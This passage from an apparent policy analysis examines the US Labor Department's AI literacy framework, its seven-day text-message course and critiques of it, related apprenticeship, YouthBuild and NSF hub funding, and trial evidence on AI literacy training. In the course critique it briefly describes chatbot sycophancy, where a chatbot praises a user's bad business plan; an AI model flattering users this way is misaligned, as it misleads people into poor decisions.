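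"Aspirations" fits the text better. In the passage for employers, the Department of Labor nearly always writes that employers "can" do something. It uses "should" once, to advise them to identify tasks where AI could help and decide how much AI literacy each role needs. An employer who decided that a role needed no AI training would still have followed that advice.

The guidance came from ETA, which pays for training and doesn't inspect workplaces. The Department's Wage and Hour Division and its safety agency, OSHA, enforce rules against employers, and neither signed the notice. The Department therefore probably didn't intend it as a warning to employers about future enforcement.

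The firmer reading has some basis, though. Suppose the furniture store's clerk pastes customers' addresses into a free chatbot, the addresses leak, and a customer sues. The customer's lawyer could point out that the government had publicly advised employers to give staff clear guidance on using AI. A court could disregard that advice, but the store would be in a better position with a written policy.

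Employers can also take on duties by contract. New Jersey suggests that boards build AI skills into on-the-job training and into courses for people who already have jobs. A board that pays for such a program could use the contract to require the employer to cover the five content areas.

Older laws still apply to any training an employer provides. Under federal wage rules, for example, a store that makes its hourly staff take an AI course generally has to pay them for the time.

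## The seven-day text-message course

On March 24, 2026, the Department of Labor launched "Make America AI-Ready", a free text-message course based on the framework. Employers don't have to offer AI training, but any worker with a phone can enroll in the course by texting READY to 20202. They then get one lesson a day for a week, each taking about ten minutes.

The course is for beginners. In *Labor Department launches AI literacy course*, the Department told Axios that it designed the course for people who may be "a little fearful of or unsure about AI". On its *AI Ready* web page, the Department says that learners need no laptop, app or Wi-Fi and can use even a basic flip phone. In its press release, *US Department of Labor launches ‘Make America AI-Ready’ initiative*, it promised to use phone numbers only to deliver the course. The Department's partner is Arist, which sells text-message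 training to large employers.

Public agencies and teachers have helped promote the course. California EDD's *DOL Free Artificial Intelligence Literacy Course* (2026), an April notice from the state's workforce agency, asks readers to tell others about it. OTAN's *New AI Course* (2026), a post from a California adult education network, suggests using the messages as reading exercises for people learning English.

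### Seven lessons and five content areas

The lessons cover all five content areas, but not quite in the order that the Department gives on its web page:

| Day | Lesson | Content area on the web page | Content area the lesson fits | Daily challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What AI is | Understand AI principles | The same | Play Quick Draw, a Google game in which AI guesses what you are sketching |
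| 2 | How AI learns | Understand AI principles | The same | Have a chatbot make fun of you in the style of a movie trailer |
| 3 | Why clear prompts matter | Explore AI uses | Direct AI effectively | Create a funny song with Udio, a music generator |
| 4 | The three parts of a prompt | Direct AI effectively | The same | Photograph the inside of your fridge and ask for two recipes |
| 5 | Five roles AI can play | Direct AI effectively | Explore AI uses | Ask for three ways to approach a problem at work |
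| 6 | Checking and improving results | Evaluate AI outputs | The same | Ask for the best local restaurants, then correct and fact-check the answer |
| 7 | Responsible use | Use AI responsibly | The same | Ask for a plan for using AI in one area of your work or life |

The Department may have swapped lessons after writing the web page. The mismatch makes little difference to someone taking the whole course, but if a teacher assigned only Day 3 to show students what AI is used for, the students would get a lesson on prompts instead.

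Day 4 is a typical lesson. Learners read that a strong prompt has a goal, some context and a description of the expected result. The Department compares this to hiring a contractor, who can't do much with "Fix my house" but can replace a particular broken tile within a budget. The furniture store clerk's second prompt would meet these criteria.

In one of that day's quiz questions, learners choose the best prompt for a trip on a tight budget. Two of the options are "Plan a trip for me" and "What's a good vacation spot?" The third gives the length of the trip, the starting city, the number of travelers and a limit of $600.

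The course follows the framework closely. The five roles on Day 5, for example, are the framework's five groups of workplace uses with friendlier names. On Day 7 the Department improves on the framework's general advice about risk by sorting uses into low, medium and high stakes. It rates meal planning as low, work emails as medium, and medical, legal, financial and safety decisions as high.

The course works less well on a flip phone. Learners can read every lesson, but all seven challenges require an online tool. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas noticed this problem in *Can the Department of Labor’s AI Readiness Course Make America AI Ready?* and suggested sending people without home internet to a public library. Without the challenges, the course is mostly reading, although the framework's first delivery principle is that people learn AI best by using it.

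### The Princeton review

The most detailed assessment comes from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. In *Make America AI Ready*, Castleman, Hafferty and colleagues (2026) judged the course on six criteria: technical accuracy, framing and ideology, scope, commercial entanglements, agency, and teaching quality. They published the review on May 5 with the text of the lessons, so readers can check most of their complaints.

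They called the course a useful start and praised four things:

- **Access:** text messages reach people where they are, and ten minutes a day is practical.
- **Checking:** the Department keeps telling learners to verify what AI produces, including images, video and audio. The reviewers liked a quiz question about a chatbot that recommends a Mexican restaurant, which turns out to have become a nail salon.
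- **Human responsibility:** in another question, a coworker submits an AI-written report without reading it, and the report contains an invented statistic. The right answer is that the coworker is responsible.
- **Honesty about errors:** learners find out early that AI can be confident and wrong, and that its training data stops at a certain date.

Others who took the course liked it for similar reasons. According to Michigan Public's *The Labor Department wants to teach you to use AI more* (2026), an NPR story, Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington Bothell, called it "a nice little course" but found it a little too rosy in places. The Department opens the course by asking what learners would do with five extra hours a week, but NPR pointed to early evidence that most people aren't getting more free time from AI.

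### The contradiction over private data

The most serious fault that Castleman and colleagues found is that the Department contradicts its own privacy advice. They traced the problem through the week:

- **Day 3:** the Department encourages learners to give AI a photo, a PDF or a recording of their own voice.
- **Day 4:** it describes supplying your own data as a "power move". Its examples include pasting in a résumé and sharing monthly expenses.
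- **Day 5:** it presents medical symptoms as a good subject for a chatbot, to learn the terms and prepare questions for a doctor.
- **Day 6:** it tells learners to share their address to find a restaurant nearby.
- **Day 7:** it tells them never to share passwords, Social Security numbers, medical records or confidential work data. Later that day it adds full income details and account numbers.

Some of these examples are weaker than others. The Day 7 list doesn't include résumés, and a question about a sore knee isn't a medical record. In the published lesson text, the restaurant exercise requires only "[your area]", which reveals much less than an address.

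The Day 5 challenge creates the clearest conflict, which the reviewers didn't list. It asks learners to put a problem they are facing at work into their favorite AI tool and "add details". The clerk could easily have pasted in twelve complaints with customers' names and addresses, two days before the Department told her never to put confidential data into outside AI tools.

Castleman and colleagues recommend teaching privacy earlier, explaining settings such as temporary chats, and replacing "never share" with a basic account of the risks. They don't think a stricter ban is the answer, because AI tools are often more useful when they have more information about the user, and the right amount to share depends on the tool, the employer's rules and what could go wrong.

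This seems right, and the Department already has a good rule for it, "share the task, not the secrets", which is what the clerk did when she replaced names with numbers. But learners don't read the rule until Day 7. It would help much more on Day 3 or 4, before the exercises with personal data.

The framework is part of the cause. Its third content area tells workers to supply relevant data and its fifth tells them to protect sensitive data, but it gives little guidance on doing both. NAWDP's summary for workforce staff has the same tension. It recommends AI for drafting résumés but warns against entering personally identifiable information into public tools, and most résumés start with a name and phone number. The framework also puts responsible use last, and the course keeps that order. But programs can change the order, and the Department wrote the Day 5 exercise specifically for this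 course.

### Quizzes with obvious answers

The reviewers' second main complaint is that most quiz questions have one obviously correct answer and several silly ones. For instance, when learners have to explain why AI confidently states false things, the wrong answers are that it likes to test people and that its internet connection was slow.

The published lessons contain 18 questions with a single correct answer, and in all 18 the correct answer is the longest, though once by only one letter. Someone who had learned nothing about AI could get a perfect score by always choosing the longest option.

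The replies don't help much either. Castleman and colleagues gave right and wrong answers to the same questions and got similar, sometimes identical, messages back. A learner who thinks a chatbot is always right therefore gets little help understanding why that is wrong. The reviewers approved of asking about an idea shortly before teaching it, which generally helps people remember. For a more advanced course, they suggested having a language model assess the answers and adapt the replies.

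They also proposed harder questions with no single answer. One is what workers can do if their employer requires everyone to use AI, which may also let the employer monitor their productivity. Another is how a loan applicant could find out whether a lender will use AI to evaluate the application.

The quizzes are weak because of how the course was designed. The framework recommends live feedback and exercises that get gradually harder, and a text-message course could provide both to some extent by changing the next message after a wrong answer.

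### An explanation that is too simple

The Department sums up AI as "patterns in, predictions out". Castleman and colleagues accept this as a starting point but think it makes AI sound more mechanical and less opaque than it is. They also object to treating prediction as guessing and training as studying. On Day 3, the Department mostly stops discussing prediction and talks about instructions and results, without connecting the two accounts.

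The Day 2 lesson contains a more practical mistake. It tells learners that when they like a response, AI "learns that approach worked". A developer may use people's ratings to train a later model, but the clerk can't train the one she is using. The framework lists training and inference as separate ideas, so the Department introduced this error when it wrote the course.

The nail salon question is also a little dated. The Department answers that ChatGPT's training data ended before the restaurant closed. Many chatbots now search the web for a question like this, so an old web page could just as easily be the cause. The advice to check before driving there is still good.

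Challenger, Gray & Christmas also found that the Department doesn't cover sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. A worker who asks whether a business plan is good may get praise for a bad one. The framework's advice against misleading prompts comes closest to covering the problem. The firm pointed out that learners can't ask questions during the course, and that people with poor judgment, who are most at risk of being misled, get little help improving it.

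### Little about work

The course comes from the Department of Labor, yet Castleman and colleagues found very little in it about work. The Department presents AI as a way for workers to be more productive and mostly skips how employers use it in hiring, performance monitoring and layoffs. The reviewers would cover these subjects in a second course, "AI 201", along with bias, surveillance and the concentration of power in a few large technology companies.

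This omission comes from the framework, which mostly covers AI that workers operate themselves. Labor advocates have a broader objection to the framework, concerning workers' rights. The course is also only seventy minutes long, but one message on Day 5 about software that screens job applications would have fit.

### Arist and the other companies

Taylor Stockton, the Department's chief innovation officer, told NPR that the Department wrote the content and that Arist delivered it for free, without a contracting process. Arist did so under the Pledge to America's Youth, a White House program for companies that support AI education. Arist (2026) said that Amazon was providing cloud services and that Meta was its advertising partner.

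Craig Holman, an ethics specialist at the advocacy group Public Citizen, told NPR that it was "exceedingly suspicious" for a company to run a government program without pay. Nobody has shown that Arist did anything improper, and free delivery saved public money. But Arist does benefit, because it can tell corporate customers that it runs a national program. Its announcement page also offers companies a demo.

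The Department also sends learners to other businesses. On Day 5 it lists 13 tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. One of them, the chart-making tool Datawrapper, doesn't use AI, its maker told NPR. Holman argued that even an unpaid list uses public resources to promote private interests. Stockton replied that the list is diverse, that people can choose whether to use the tools, and that the Department isn't endorsing any company. His defense is reasonable for the chatbots, since beginners need to know where to find one and the Department listed four competing ones.

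The course works less well on its last day, when the Department refers learners to an AI summit that Arist sponsored and that featured the self-help speakers Tony Robbins and Dean Graziosi. The summit appeared to be free, but Castleman and colleagues wondered which paid sessions or products the speakers might offer there. They also noted that Graziosi had drawn attention for his part in other problematic training programs. A community college course or the local job center would have been a safer recommendation for a job seeker and would have fit the framework's principle on further learning just as well.

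At least one other link needed more checking. According to Michigan Public, the Department directs learners to a video of 101 uses for AI, including asking a chatbot whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat. Someone who trusted a wrong answer could be poisoned. Stockton declined to answer questions about it, and the Department didn't reply to NPR's later requests for comment.

### Did AI write the lessons?

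Castleman and colleagues suspect that AI wrote the course, though they don't insist on it. One of them ran selected passages through Pangram, a program that tries to detect AI writing, and the result suggested that AI had generated all of the text. They say they give this result little weight. They also think AI authorship would explain some of the course's faults. A model might repeat old explanations of how AI works, and generating each lesson separately could account for the changes in terminology and the contradictory privacy advice.

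The public record doesn't show whether anyone used AI to write the lessons. Stockton said the Department developed the content, but staff could have used AI to do so. Arist lists "AI-powered course creation" among the services that make the program possible, but doesn't say whether anyone used it for these lessons. People can also write contradictory lessons without AI, especially if several of them divide up the work.

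If the Department used AI to write the course, the reviewers think it should have said so, because it could have used its own text to teach learners about the benefits and risks of AI. They don't object to the use of AI itself. They also think a human editor should have caught the contradictions, a criticism that applies whether or not AI wrote the first draft.

### No public results

As of early December 2026, the Department and Arist don't appear to have published how many people enrolled, how many finished or what they learned. They also don't appear to have replied publicly to the Princeton review, revised the lessons or released a second course. The Department links learners to more advanced resources at the end, but Challenger, Gray & Christmas found no way to continue to another lesson.

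The claims of success so far are vague. About a week after the launch, Stockton spoke of "tremendous positive feedback" in GovCIO Media & Research's *DOL’s AI-Ready Initiative Gains Early Traction with Nationwide Rollout*. By then, only the earliest learners could have completed the seven-day course.

In late March, Arist's chief executive, Michael Ioffe, said that early data showed the course "very, very meaningfully increases AI usage". He gave no figure, and people can use AI more without becoming more skilled at it. A clerk who pasted customer complaints into a chatbot every day would count as a success by this measure, even without learning to use it well.

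At the end of the course, the Department asks learners how often they use AI. The lowest answer is "Not yet, but I'm more open to it now", so nobody can report being less keen than before. The sample opening question on the web page is about expertise, and the highest of its three answers is "I use it sometimes". Comparing answers to the two questions wouldn't clearly measure change, and people who dropped out would be missing from the second set.

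Arist also says that daily short lessons lead to eight times the completion rate of traditional online courses. This is a general claim about its method, not a result from this course, and it can only be true if at most 12.5 percent of people finish the traditional courses.

The Department could easily collect better evidence by texting learners a short version of the workforce board's error-finding exercise before the first lesson and after the last. Publishing how many people enrolled and how many finished would be even easier.

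### Canada's longer course

Canada announced its own free program, the National AI Literacy Initiative, in September 2026. The government is spending C$13 million on it and working with the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii). The program has separate courses for college and university students, schoolteachers and the general public.

The widely reported target of one million people is for students, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ottawa launches free AI training program targeting 1 million Canadians* (2026). The program also aims to reach 50,000 teachers by 2031. Across both groups, it comes to about C$12 per person, not counting anyone who takes the public course.

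The student course is also self-paced and takes about three hours, according to *Canadians can sign up for the government's free AI basics course* (Mountjoy, 2026). That is more than twice as long as the American course. Participating colleges can get extra materials for particular fields, such as nursing and journalism. The Canadian government lists recognizing bias, misinformation and privacy risks among the course's main aims. The Department of Labor's lessons touch on all three, but bias gets little more than a sentence on Day 2.

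American workers got their course sooner than Canadians and can start it with one text message. Canada opened its student and teacher courses on September 21 but did not plan to start the public course until December 4, through community organizations, with an open online version to follow. A Canadian worker who wanted to learn about AI in October would have needed another option, such as the short courses on the government's job website.

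Canada has at least given the public a number to check. That target may not be demanding, though, because Amii's existing program already included 61 institutions with more than 900,000 students. The government could come close to a million on paper by offering the course to all those students, even if few took it.

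## Apprenticeships and state hubs built on the framework

In April 2026, the Department of Labor began linking programs to its guidance. Within a month it announced a national contract to bring AI skills into Registered Apprenticeships, an agreement with the National Science Foundation (NSF) on AI hubs for the states, and a website for organizations that run apprenticeships. In July it awarded two rounds of grants that it also connected to AI.

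None of these programs makes following the framework a condition of funding. The table shows the status of the four funded programs in early December 2026.

| Program | Money announced | Money awarded | Role of the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI apprenticeship contract | No value given | No winner announced | Cited as related policy |
| State and territory hubs | $168 million to $224 million | No hubs named | Hubs "should draw on" guidance such as the framework |
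| YouthBuild | $98 million | $100 million to 66 organizations | Not named, but grantees must teach AI literacy |
| Apprenticeship incentive payments | $145 million | Nearly $162 million to five organizations | Not mentioned in the award announcement |

The Department and NSF don't appear to have published how much recipients have spent, or how many apprentices have had any AI training.

Some of this work also began before the framework existed. On December 10, 2025, the Department was looking for possible contractors on AI and apprenticeships, according to SamSearch (2025), a site that lists federal contracts. The Department signed the YouthBuild rules two weeks later. The framework gave these programs a common vocabulary, but most of them would probably have gone ahead without it.

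### A national contractor for apprenticeships

On April 1, the US Department of Labor announced that it would hire one contractor to work with employers and industry associations across the country. The contract has three priorities:

- Add AI training, tools and curricula to existing apprenticeship programs.
- Expand apprenticeships in jobs that build, manage or apply AI.
- Train more workers for data centers, telecommunications and advanced manufacturing.

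Only the first priority is mainly about AI literacy. Under the third, an apprentice could learn to install cooling equipment in a data center without using a chatbot. The announcement doesn't say how the contractor should divide its time, and it sets no target for the number of apprentices who learn AI skills.

The contractor will write training modules and apprenticeship standards, the documents that set out what an apprentice has to learn. According to HigherGov's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Skills in Registered Apprenticeships* (2026), a listing on another contract-tracking site, the contractor will also collect or develop free AI resources, report on how AI affects different industries and develop frameworks for increasing AI literacy. This last task could produce the industry-specific guidance the Department said in February it wanted to add.

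The contract lasts one year, with four optional years. The Department gave no dollar value, but HigherGov lists two similar contracts from June 2026 that offer a rough guide. The Research Triangle Institute's is worth up to $11.9 million over five years to expand apprenticeships in defense, and the WTIA Workforce Institute's is worth up to $8.7 million to do the same in cybersecurity. An AI contract of that size would come to about $2 million a year for the whole country.

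Bids were due on April 17. More than seven months later, the Department doesn't appear to have announced a winner, though contract awards can take a while to show up in public databases. HigherGov's summary gives a start date of June 1, 2027, but doesn't make clear whether this applies to the whole contract or only the optional years. If it applies to the whole contract, apprentices won't see any of this work until the second half of 2027.

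### The apprenticeship portal

The apprenticeship portal that the US Department of Labor launched on April 29 is the program most directly based on the framework. Its industry modules cover education, finance, healthcare and advanced manufacturing, among others, and it gives employers three ways to bring AI into an apprenticeship:

- **Join** an existing national program, which saves an employer from designing one.
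- **Create** a new program for a job focused on AI.
- **Update** an existing program to include AI skills.

Updating apprenticeships matters most for AI literacy because it can reach people training as electricians or medical assistants who have no plans to work in AI. The workforce board's six-hour course would take up only about 4 percent of the 144-hour minimum that federal rules recommend for apprentices' classroom instruction each year.

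The US Department of Labor's *AI Skills and Literacy in Registered Apprenticeship*, a page on the portal, turns the framework's five content areas into five skills. Four match closely, but the fifth, applying workplace rules, is narrower than the framework's account of responsible use. An employer with no AI rules could conclude that it had nothing to teach about responsible use.

For general training, the page suggests optional free courses from outside companies, with a note that the Department doesn't endorse them. These courses are the easiest way to start, but they don't follow the framework's advice to teach AI through the tasks of a particular job. The industry modules fit that advice better.

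### AI literacy in YouthBuild

YouthBuild is the only one of these programs that requires AI literacy. It is a WIOA program for people aged 16 to 24, most of whom left high school without a diploma. They study, learn a trade and build or renovate housing for people who are homeless or have low incomes. YouthBuild counts as a pre-apprenticeship, which prepares people for a Registered Apprenticeship.

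The US Department of Labor (2025) offered $98 million in YouthBuild funding in December 2025 and expected to make about 57 grants. In July 2026, it awarded $100 million to 66 organizations in 32 states (US Department of Labor, *2025 DOL YouthBuild Grant Awards*, 2026). Applicants couldn't budget more than $23,000 per participant, so the grants should reach at least 4,300 young people.

The US Department of Labor's *YouthBuild 2025*, which sets the rules for applicants, requires grantees to include AI literacy in the education part of the program, which takes up at least half of the time. The requirement is fairly light. AI literacy takes up one clause in a section worth 14 of the 104 available points. An applicant who leaves it out could lose some of those points, but the omission isn't grounds for disqualification. The rules set no minimum number of hours for AI literacy.

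Applicants could earn one bonus point by building AI literacy into the job training as well. To get it, they had to name the AI skills they would teach, explain how they would teach them and describe how they would track each participant's progress. This is stricter than the framework, which doesn't ask anyone to track individual learners. But one point out of 104 is a small incentive, and applicants could get the same bonus for teaching shipbuilding skills.

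The rules' examples of suitable AI skills match four of the framework's five content areas, all except exploring uses, in nearly the same wording as the August 2025 letter. The rules couldn't refer to the framework because the Department signed them seven weeks before publishing it. Applicants still had 17 days between its publication and the deadline, so a few may have used it anyway.

The grants started in July 2026, but grantees could spend the first four months hiring staff and recruiting, so some may not have enrolled their first participants until November. Grantees can serve participants until the end of October 2028.

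The Department will judge them on seven measures, including employment, earnings and credentials, but none is specifically about AI. The one new measure is the share of participants who enter a Registered Apprenticeship within a year of leaving. The goal is 10 percent, or roughly 430 people if grantees enroll the minimum number.

### What a construction trainee learns

The University of Arkansas Pulaski Technical College won one of the YouthBuild grants, worth about $1.5 million, and has one of the more detailed AI plans. It will train 66 young people in construction, in groups that attend full time for six months. They will help build tiny homes for people who have been homeless. The college plans to add several kinds of AI training:

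| Planned activity | Closest content area |
|---|---|
| Introductory lessons on AI | Understand AI principles |
| Labs on AI in digital blueprints and modeling | Explore AI uses |
| Estimating materials with AI and checking against manual calculations | Direct AI effectively; Evaluate AI outputs |
| Evaluating safety checklists and building sequences written by AI | Evaluate AI outputs |
| None mentioned | Use AI responsibly |

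In the estimating exercise, a trainee might ask a chatbot how much drywall she needs for a tiny home 20 feet long and 8 feet wide, with walls 8 feet high. The chatbot might recommend 16 sheets, including 10 percent for waste.

She then works it out by hand, ignoring the door and windows. The walls are 56 feet around and 8 feet high, or 448 square feet. A standard sheet covers 32 square feet, so the walls need 14 sheets. The ceiling, which the chatbot had left out, is another 160 square feet, or five sheets. That makes 19, and with 10 percent added for waste she needs 21.

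This is a good exercise because it teaches the trainee both an ordinary construction skill and a way to check AI. She also learns that her prompt contributed to the error because it didn't mention the ceiling. She can catch the error only because someone has taught her to estimate drywall, so a program that replaced the manual calculation with the chatbot would save some time but lose most of the benefit.

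Nothing on a safety checklist shows that a hazard has been left out, so omissions are harder to catch than in an estimate, where a missing ceiling shows up in the arithmetic. The college plans to have working construction professionals help teach, which should matter more for the checklists than for the estimating exercise.

The college's summary doesn't mention responsible use. It would be easy to add, for instance by discussing whether a trainee may upload a client's blueprints to a chatbot, or who is responsible if a crew follows a bad checklist.

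Other grantees' summaries contain less about AI literacy. At Rancho Cielo, in Salinas, California, instructors will use AI to generate floor plans for tiny homes, and students will take an introductory seminar in 3D printing. It isn't clear that either activity teaches AI literacy. The summary for the Sealaska Heritage Institute in Alaska doesn't mention AI. Each summary is only a paragraph long, so the institute may have a plan, but the public can't tell from the summaries how each grantee will meet the requirement.

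### How much of the apprenticeship money concerns AI

The Department also funds apprenticeships through the Pay-for-Performance Incentive Payments Program. Cummings (2026), in *DOL Targets AI, Defense, and Nuclear With $145M Apprenticeship Grants*, described it as a $145 million program for AI, shipbuilding, defense, semiconductors and nuclear energy. The final amount was higher. On July 7, the US Department of Labor awarded nearly $162 million to five organizations:

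| Recipient | Award | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Florida Department of Commerce | $40.0 million | Defense and shipbuilding |
| Jobs for the Future | $40.0 million | Infrastructure for AI, semiconductors and nuclear energy |
| Wireless Infrastructure Association | $29.9 million | Telecommunications |
| Clark University | $27.0 million | Information technology |
| ASE Foundation | $25.0 million | Car and truck repair |

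The Department names AI only in the Jobs for the Future award, which makes up about a quarter of the total and also covers semiconductors and nuclear energy. The award pays for apprenticeships in building and maintaining these industries' infrastructure, which is different from learning to use AI. An electrician who wires a data center would fit the description. Some of Clark University's information technology apprentices may also work with AI, but the Department doesn't say so in its announcement.

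It would be wrong to count the $162 million, or even the $40 million, as spending on AI literacy. That isn't a reason to object to the program, since data centers need electricians.

At least 85 percent of each award goes to apprenticeship sponsors, the employers and other organizations that run the programs. They receive payments when their apprentices stay in the program and make progress. The Department expected sponsors to start applying in the fall of 2026, so most of the money had probably not reached them by early December.

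### The agreement with the National Science Foundation

The program with the largest announced budget is TechAccess: AI-Ready America. NSF, the federal agency that funds much of the country's scientific research, launched it on March 25 to pay for a "coordination hub" in each state and territory and the District of Columbia. A week later, the US Department of Labor announced that it had signed a memorandum of understanding with NSF to support the program.

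The Department's announcement mentions up to $224 million in NSF funding for up to 56 hubs. The Department's role is to connect the hubs with job centers, apprenticeships, the framework and its own AI Workforce Hub. The two agencies also agreed to study how AI is changing the labor market.

The $224 million is also a maximum. Each hub gets $1 million a year for three years, or $168 million for all 56. The total reaches $224 million only if every hub gets a fourth year, which NSF will grant only to hubs that show a compelling need.

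### What a hub does

In NSF's *TechAccess* (2026), the call for proposals, NSF gives the hubs five main jobs:

- Keep a public list of AI courses, equipment and support services in the state.
- Write a plan for making the state ready for AI.
- Help small businesses, local governments and others set up AI tools.
- Coordinate AI training among schools, colleges, employers and workforce agencies.
- Bring together organizations in the state's most important industries.

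A hub coordinates training but isn't supposed to teach it. The workforce board could ask its hub to list the six-hour course and tell other boards about it, but the board would still need to pay the instructor from its regular WIOA budget. The furniture store might get more from a hub, because an adviser could help it set up an AI tool for customer complaints.

NSF says hubs "should draw on" national guidance "such as" the framework when they coordinate training, so a hub could choose another framework or combine several. NSF also wants hubs to help people prove their skills, for example through digital badges and tests of competence. The framework has no test or levels, so hubs will have to find these elsewhere or develop them. If each hub does this separately, an employer in Texas may not know what skills a badge from Ohio represents.

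NSF plans to fund a national lead organization that could help prevent this by sharing materials and good practice among the hubs. NSF's *TechAccess* web page gave the budget as up to $3 million a year for up to five years, but NSF raised the limit to $5 million a year when it invited proposals.

Every hub gets $1 million a year, regardless of the size of the state. That is less than three cents for each resident of California and about $1.70 for each resident of Wyoming. A small state could do a lot with that amount, but California's hub will probably have to concentrate on a few industries or regions.

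### Who can run a hub

Any organization that normally qualifies for NSF funding can apply to run a state hub, including universities and nonprofits, so a hub doesn't have to be a state agency. Each institution may submit only one proposal. NSF is looking for lead organizations that can bring together partners from across their state and have the staff to run a hub. It chooses winners through a merit review, using its standard criteria and some extra ones for this program.

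NSF plans to choose 10 hubs in the first round, 20 in the second and the rest in the third. First-round proposals were due on July 16, 2026, but NSF doesn't appear to have named any hubs as of early December. Second-round applicants must send a letter of intent by December 15 and a full proposal by January 15, 2027. Third-round proposals aren't due until July 2027, so up to 26 states and territories will wait at least until then for a hub.

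## Whether AI literacy training works

The Department of Labor cites no evaluation of AI literacy training in its framework and has published no results from its own course. The case for such training depends on three claims: that it makes people better at using AI, that it makes them better at judging AI output, and that it improves their jobs and pay. A course could easily make people better at using AI without improving their judgment of its output or their jobs and pay.

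The best test of these claims is a randomized trial, in which researchers decide by lottery who gets the training. The trained and untrained groups should then be alike on average in everything else, so the training is the most likely cause of any large difference that appears later. Few such trials cover ordinary workers learning the basics of AI.

### Training compared with access alone

Workers who get an AI tool may benefit from it without any training. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon and colleagues (2025) randomly chose which of 7,137 workers got an AI tool. Workers with the tool spent less time on email, but their time in meetings didn't change significantly. A fair trial of training therefore needs a comparison group that has the same tool but no training.

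Access to an AI model isn't always enough to improve people's work. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, some with a language model and some without. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

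The doctors gained almost nothing from a tool that could outperform them, so training had plenty of room to help. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions later work suggesting that doctors benefit more from models when they also get AI literacy training. But comparing trials with different doctors and cases can't show how much of the improvement comes from the training.

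Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned people to study on their own for a few days with either AI or manuals, articles and recorded lessons. People gained more from AI if they were good at writing prompts and at filtering and verifying the answers. Grades and prior knowledge mattered much less.

These skills are close to the framework's third and fourth content areas, so the result is encouraging. However, only access to AI was assigned by lottery, not skill at using it. People who write careful prompts may be careful in other ways too, and a six-hour course might not make other people equally careful.

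### The experiment at Gap

The most relevant trial with employees took place at the clothing retailer Gap. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) studied 388 staff who all had Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The researchers work for Microsoft.

Half the staff got a standard lesson on Copilot's features and basic prompts. The other half learned to treat Copilot as a "thought partner" and practiced refining its answers over several rounds. Then everyone wrote a response to concerns about AI at the company. The thought-partner group averaged 18.1 points out of 20 and the standard group 17.3, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

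The researchers then looked at perfect scores, a comparison they chose after seeing that most people had reached the maximum. In the thought-partner group, 77 percent of documents got full marks, compared with 62 percent in the standard group. This looks like a clear gain, but many people never handed in a document:

| | Standard lesson | Thought-partner lesson |
|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 194 | 194 |
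| Handed in a document | 123 | 87 |
| Got a perfect score | 76 | 67 |
| Perfect scores, as a share of documents | 62% | 77% |
| Perfect scores, as a share of people assigned | 39% | 35% |

The thought-partner group did slightly worse when everyone was counted, including those who didn't finish. Those who finished may have been the most motivated. The standard group also worked in the morning, while the thought-partner group worked in the afternoon after a frustrating exercise. An AI model did the grading, and human graders were much stricter.

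In that earlier exercise, pairs of employees wrote a plan together. Half the pairs had to discuss the plan on a video call and then have Copilot write a draft from the transcript. They averaged 10.7 points out of 22, while pairs who worked however they liked averaged 15.6. Many pairs couldn't get the call to work, and the grading model was biased toward longer documents, but these problems probably don't explain the whole gap. A course that teaches one fixed way to work with AI could make some people worse at their jobs.

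Every employee at Gap got some kind of lesson, so the experiment can't show whether a basic lesson is better than none. It is plausible that ordinary workers get better results from the tool with training than without, but this is still poorly tested.

Good work with AI also isn't proof that the worker has learned anything. In *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to use AI. AI narrowed the productivity gap between people with more and less education, but the gap was still there in a follow-up exercise without AI. This matters for AI literacy because workers have to rely partly on their own skill to check AI answers.

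### Short lessons and overreliance

Overreliance means accepting AI output that the user should have checked or rejected. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested whether a short text could reduce overreliance. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian high school seniors to read either a basic introduction to ChatGPT or a longer version that also explained how it works, where it fails and how to use it well. Students spent about four minutes on the longer text.

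Each student then saw eight math puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, four right and four wrong, and decided whether to use each answer.

| | Longer text | Basic text |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers | 49% | 56% |
| Rejected correct answers | 37% | 19% |
| Bad decisions out of eight, on average | 3.4 | 3.0 |

The small drop in accepting wrong answers could easily be due to chance, but the rise in rejecting correct ones was statistically significant. The lesson seems to have made students more suspicious without making them better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

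The experiment had too few students to rule out a useful effect. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a range from 27 points less overreliance to 13 points more. Puppart and Aru also cite two earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce overreliance. The results may differ because people trust the simulated AI used in those experiments differently from a real chatbot.

The students who read the longer text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, so a provider that relied on a satisfaction survey would have called the lesson a success.

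A basic weakness of general warnings is that they don't tell people which answer is wrong. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* describes two experiments in which people classified images of shapes with advice from an AI system that gradually got worse. Urging them to be skeptical didn't improve their performance and tended to harm it.

### Lessons with practice

A longer lesson with practice had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues gave French pupils aged about 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop. The pupils learned how language models work and fail, then predicted whether a prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, and half of the prompts left out important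 information.

Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 52 percent of the poor prompts, compared with 67 percent for pupils who hadn't. When they used a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the other pupils. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their final scores were modestly higher. The two groups accepted good prompts at similar rates, so the workshop pupils, unlike the Estonian students, don't seem to have become suspicious of everything.

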